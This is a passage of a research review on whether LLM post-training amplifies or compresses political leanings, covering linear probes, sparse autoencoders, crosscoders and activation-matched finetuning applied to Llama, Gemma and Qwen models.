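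It is also unclear how much opinionated material real post-training data contains. Liu and colleagues still found amplification when they mixed their opinion data with up to five times as many general-knowledge questions, but opinions made up a sixth of even the most diluted mixture. In the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data that Ceron and colleagues sampled, less than 3% of documents were left- or right-leaning, although the split between left and right was as uneven as in some of Liu and colleagues' more skewed mixtures. Nobody has tested whether post-training amplifies an imbalance like that when political material is such a small share of the data.

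### Developers' own recipes

Neither study shows which stage moved the answers in a released assistant. All their models had 8B parameters or fewer, and neither study used Meta's or Alibaba's post-training data. For example, the large shift towards China that Bladon and Bent found in Qwen 2.5 7B could have come from fine-tuning, preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, and Alibaba hasn't released the checkpoints that would show which.

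Olmo 3 would be the obvious model to test because its checkpoints are published. Running Bhatia and colleagues' 550 prompts five times on each of four checkpoints would take only 11,000 replies. The results would show at which stage one real assistant's stances moved, but not whether the training method or the data was responsible.

The closest evidence from a leading developer is a 2026 report by Google DeepMind's interpretability team on two of the company's models. The team applied only SFT to the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the finished models. The SFT-only models behaved very similarly to the finished ones on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks, and on 50,000 real user prompts. The team had expected later stages to matter more, and it cautions that the result may not hold for other companies' models.

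None of those tests covered opinions on contested questions, but the refusal results are relevant because refusals can account for much of a measured shift. If Gemini's willingness to take a side on abortion follows the same pattern, SFT would be the stage to examine first. Changing the behaviour might still be difficult, since Google DeepMind found in a follow-up that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often failed to remove the trait from the model.

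## Does the shift reach the model's internal representations?

Two models can give the same balanced answer about abortion and still differ internally. One might hardly distinguish Democratic arguments from Republican ones, while the other distinguishes them well but doesn't take a side. Their stance distributions would be identical, but a different prompt or further training might bring out a lean more easily in the second model. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the numbers each model computes before it produces any words.

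### Finding a partisan direction

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers per token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one property of the text from these numbers. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results to get a score:

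s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

Training the probe sets its weights so that, say, Republican text scores high and Democratic text scores low. These weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a probe at every layer to predict the author's party. The probes did little better than chance in the first few layers but worked well from layer 14 on. At layer 18, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time, or 93.5% for tweets left out of training. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that probes could detect political leaning well from the middle layers on in several other models.

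When Tam asked Instruct for each author's party, it was right for only 64.4% of the tweets. The two percentages measure different things, but if each party's probe scores follow a bell curve, the probe would classify roughly 83% of tweets correctly. The activations therefore contain partisan information that the model's answers don't show. The comparison favours the probe, though, because it was trained on labelled tweets and the model was given no examples. The probe may also have learned to recognise individual politicians, if the same people's tweets appeared in both the training and test data.

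A probe can also fit its training examples by chance. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 48 prompts, half of them about topics that are politically sensitive in China. The probes classified every prompt correctly, but so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With thousands of activations and only 48 examples, some set of weights will nearly always fit the labels. On prompts left out of training, the probes trained on shuffled labels got about 50% right, while the real ones got 73% to 100%. Tam's probe avoids this problem because she had far more tweets than activations and tested it on tweets left out of training.

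### Llama before and after post-training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam applied the layer 18 probe to the base and Instruct versions of Llama as they processed her 84 sentence openings, which cover political, historical, scientific and everyday topics.

| Partisan score | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
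| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The base model's highest score came from the prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes". The model continued in the foundation's voice, with "free enterprise, limited government, individual freedom". Instruct called the foundation a conservative think tank and listed its positions. The lowest score came from "The ACLU fights for", about a civil liberties group. The base model wrote about the group as "we", and Instruct again gave a list. The two models gave similar advice on how to cook a steak and had almost the same score.

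The Heritage Foundation opening alone accounts for more than a quarter of the variance in the base model's scores. Without it, the standard deviation would be about 0.20, which is still nearly three times Instruct's.

Tam concludes that post-training compressed the partisan signal without removing it. The main weakness, which she admits, is that she trained the probe only on Instruct. The base model may arrange its activations differently, so its scores don't show whether it leans Republican or Democratic. Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080, with standard deviations below 0.1. The base model's score for the Heritage Foundation opening is about 12 standard deviations above the Republican average. No sentence opening is that Republican, so the probe was probably also picking up something else in the base model.

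The two models may also have had different kinds of input. Tam doesn't say whether she gave Instruct its chat template, but its replies restate the opening instead of continuing it, which suggests she did. For the tweets, she used the activations at the last token. If she did the same for the openings, the base model's scores come from words such as "promotes" and "is", while Instruct's all come from the same template marker. This alone could make Instruct's scores more alike. Running both models on plain text would show how much of the compression remains.

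### Policy features

Tam used a sparse autoencoder to see what the partisan scores consist of. This second, smaller network rewrites a set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The features often respond to a recognisable kind of text. Her dictionary had 32,768 features, and any one input could use 64 of them.

She read the tweets that most strongly activated the partisan features and identified five features with clear policy content, such as progressive advocacy or attacks on the Biden administration. In the base model, these features activated only occasionally. One for social justice advocacy activated on openings about abortion and Planned Parenthood, but also on openings about healthy breakfasts and buying a car. In Instruct, none of the five activated on any of the 84 openings.

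The result of zero is limited evidence because the autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a feature ranked 65th would look completely absent. Instruct used only 244 different features across all the openings, compared with 706 in the base model. If the template made Instruct's activations more alike, many features could have dropped out for reasons unrelated to politics.

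Instruct's average score in the table, 0.169, is higher than the average Republican tweet's, even though its replies were balanced. The features help explain why. About a fifth of the score came from a single feature for formal writing with numbered lists, which was more common in Republicans' tweets. Another 68% came from a constant of 0.114 built into the autoencoder. This constant is higher than either party's average on the scale Tam reports, so it can't be the average position of congressional tweets, as she takes it to be.

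When Tam artificially strengthened policy features in both models, the base model's text became partisan and Instruct's stayed balanced. She concludes that post-training severed the link between partisan features and output. That conclusion is too strong, because in *The Amplifying Mirror* she had changed Instruct's stance on some issues by pushing its activations along the whole partisan direction. The direction is also an imperfect left-right scale, since a push towards the Republican side produced text against repealing Obamacare.

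### What a probe trained on the base would add

The next step is to train a second probe on the base model's activations for the same tweets. If it separated the parties about as well as the first probe, the base model must already have represented the distinction. Applying each probe to the other model's activations would show whether the two models represent it in the same direction.

The tweets would also provide a scale for each model. In Instruct, the average Republican and Democratic tweets are 0.166 apart, so even its "compressed" range of 0.399 is 2.4 times the gap between the parties. Nobody has measured this gap in the base model. If it were 0.6, the base model's range would be 2.9 times the gap, and post-training would have compressed the range very little relative to the gap.

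Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, made this kind of comparison for truthfulness. They used the same two Llama models, a Mistral pair, and versions of both base models that had only supervised fine-tuning. Their probes distinguished true statements from false ones, such as statements about which country a city is in. In the Llama pair, a probe trained on the base model worked about as well on Instruct as Instruct's own probe did, with accuracies differing by less than 4 percentage points on each of six sets of statements.

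Du and colleagues also looked for where each model stores facts. They copied activations from a true statement into the model while it processed a false one, one position at a time, and recorded how far its answer moved towards "true". The positions that mattered were nearly the same in the base model and Instruct, with correlations of 0.98 or more. (They set the weaker half of the range to zero before computing the correlations, which probably makes the match look a little closer.)

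The base model's refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, had very little similarity to the one in either post-trained version. Post-training seems to have substantially changed Llama's representation of what to refuse while leaving its representation of facts mostly unchanged.

Partisanship could resemble either of these. I expect knowledge of which party makes which argument to survive post-training because it is factual, whereas declining to take a side may be more like refusing. Tam's results fit this guess, but confirming it would require a probe trained on the base model.

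Du and colleagues also tried to explain why post-trained models differ in confidence from their base models. They examined neurons that control how widely a model spreads its predictions and found largely the same neurons, with similar properties, in both models. The sharpening in survey answers must therefore have some other cause.

### Comparing models feature by feature

A crosscoder can find differences between the base and post-trained models that a probe would miss because the researcher didn't think to look for them. It is a sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary of features for both models and gives each feature a separate strength in each. If a feature has zero strength in the base model, post-training seems to have added it.

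*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the internal features of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were in the base model too. The crosscoder's training penalises strong features, which can push a feature to zero in the base model when the feature is only weaker there. Post-training can therefore appear to have created a feature that it only amplified, as with political leans.

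A corrected crosscoder found features much more specific to the chat model, including ones that responded to false claims by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of harmful request. None of the examples Minder and colleagues describe is a political position. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's markers, which is another reason to check whether two models had the same input. Even the corrected version can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

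Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did find political features when they compared models from different developers. They found a feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Changing the strength of these features changed what the models wrote about China and the United States. But the models differ in both pre-training data and post-training, so the comparison can't show which of the two produced either feature. Comparing Qwen3-8B with its own base model would be more informative.

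### China-related prompts in Qwen

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, did compare a Qwen base with its post-trained version, Qwen 2.5 7B. Their method looks for behaviour that appears only on certain topics, without specifying the topics in advance:

1. Make a copy of the base model and train it to reproduce the post-trained model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts.
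2. Give new prompts to both the trained copy and the post-trained model.
3. Measure the remaining gap between their activations on each prompt, and rank the topics by average gap.

The copy should learn whatever post-training changed across ordinary prompts. A large remaining gap on a topic then suggests that the post-trained model does something on that topic that the ordinary prompts didn't reveal.

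Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the new prompts in 518 groups of ten. For Qwen, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics had the largest gap, about 4.4 standard deviations above average. By chance, the largest of 518 gaps would usually be about 3 standard deviations above average. When Haselhorst and colleagues ran the same procedure on a Llama 2 base model and its post-trained version, the gap for the China group was below average. Post-training therefore does not produce an unusually large gap on these topics in every model.

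This is good evidence that Qwen's post-training changed how the model processes these prompts in particular. It doesn't show what the change was, since refusing, repeating official positions and answering more cautiously could all produce a gap. The paper states with "high confidence" in one appendix that the behaviour was deliberate, but correctly says in its limitations section that such a comparison can't establish intent. The evidence would be stronger with more than one control pair, and with groups of prompts on topics that are sensitive in other countries.

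The result for a DeepSeek 7B model was much weaker, at 1.76 standard deviations by the same measure. About 20 of 518 groups would exceed that by chance. The paper describes that checkpoint as a base model, so it is unclear whether the result is evidence about post-training.

The Qwen result points to post-training, as does Bladon and Bent's finding that post-training shifted the same model strongly towards China. But Bladon and Bent deliberately left out the most sensitive topics, so the internal gap may reflect a different change from the one they measured.

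The method is also a poor measure of the total size of a shift. If post-training made Qwen give both-sides answers to everything, the copy would learn to do the same from ordinary prompts, and most of that change would disappear from the ranking. A topic could therefore have a small remaining gap even if the model's answers on it had changed completely.

### Why internal distances have no natural unit

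A total variation distance of 0.40 means that 40% of the answers would have to change. An internal distance of 0.40 has no such meaning, because models can use different scales for their activations and still give identical answers. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies the activations h by its weights W:

W × h = (W / 2) × (2h)

Doubling the activations and halving the weights leaves the output unchanged but doubles every distance between activations. Probe scores also depend on an arbitrary scale, since doubling a probe's weights doubles its scores without changing how well it separates the parties.

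Minder and colleagues found that activations were larger in Gemma's chat model than in its base model, so part of the distance between their activations is a difference in size. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, and Haselhorst and colleagues had to adjust for this to stop the deepest layers from dominating their training.

Cosine distance compares only the directions of two sets of activations, so differences in their size don't affect it. In the Qwen comparison, the average remaining cosine distance was about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 2. Nobody knows what cosine distance corresponds to a changed answer on immigration. The internal change needed to reverse an answer depends on how strongly the model already favored it, so a small change can reverse one answer while a much larger change leaves another the same.

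Some internal differences may not affect the output. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the activations of Gemma's chat and base models. They then fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions were from the real chat model's. Adding the autoencoder's reconstruction of the difference removed 88% of that gap, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. The autoencoder reproduced only 82% of the variance in the activations, and they take this as a hint that some of the internal difference is irrelevant to behaviour.

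Their test measures an internal difference by its effect on the model's predictions, which is more useful than measuring the distance between activations. The same approach could work for contested questions. A researcher could add one group of features from the assistant to its base model and record how many percentage points the stance distribution moves. If features for list formatting moved it by 2 points and features for declining to take a side moved it by 30, she would know which internal change mattered to users.
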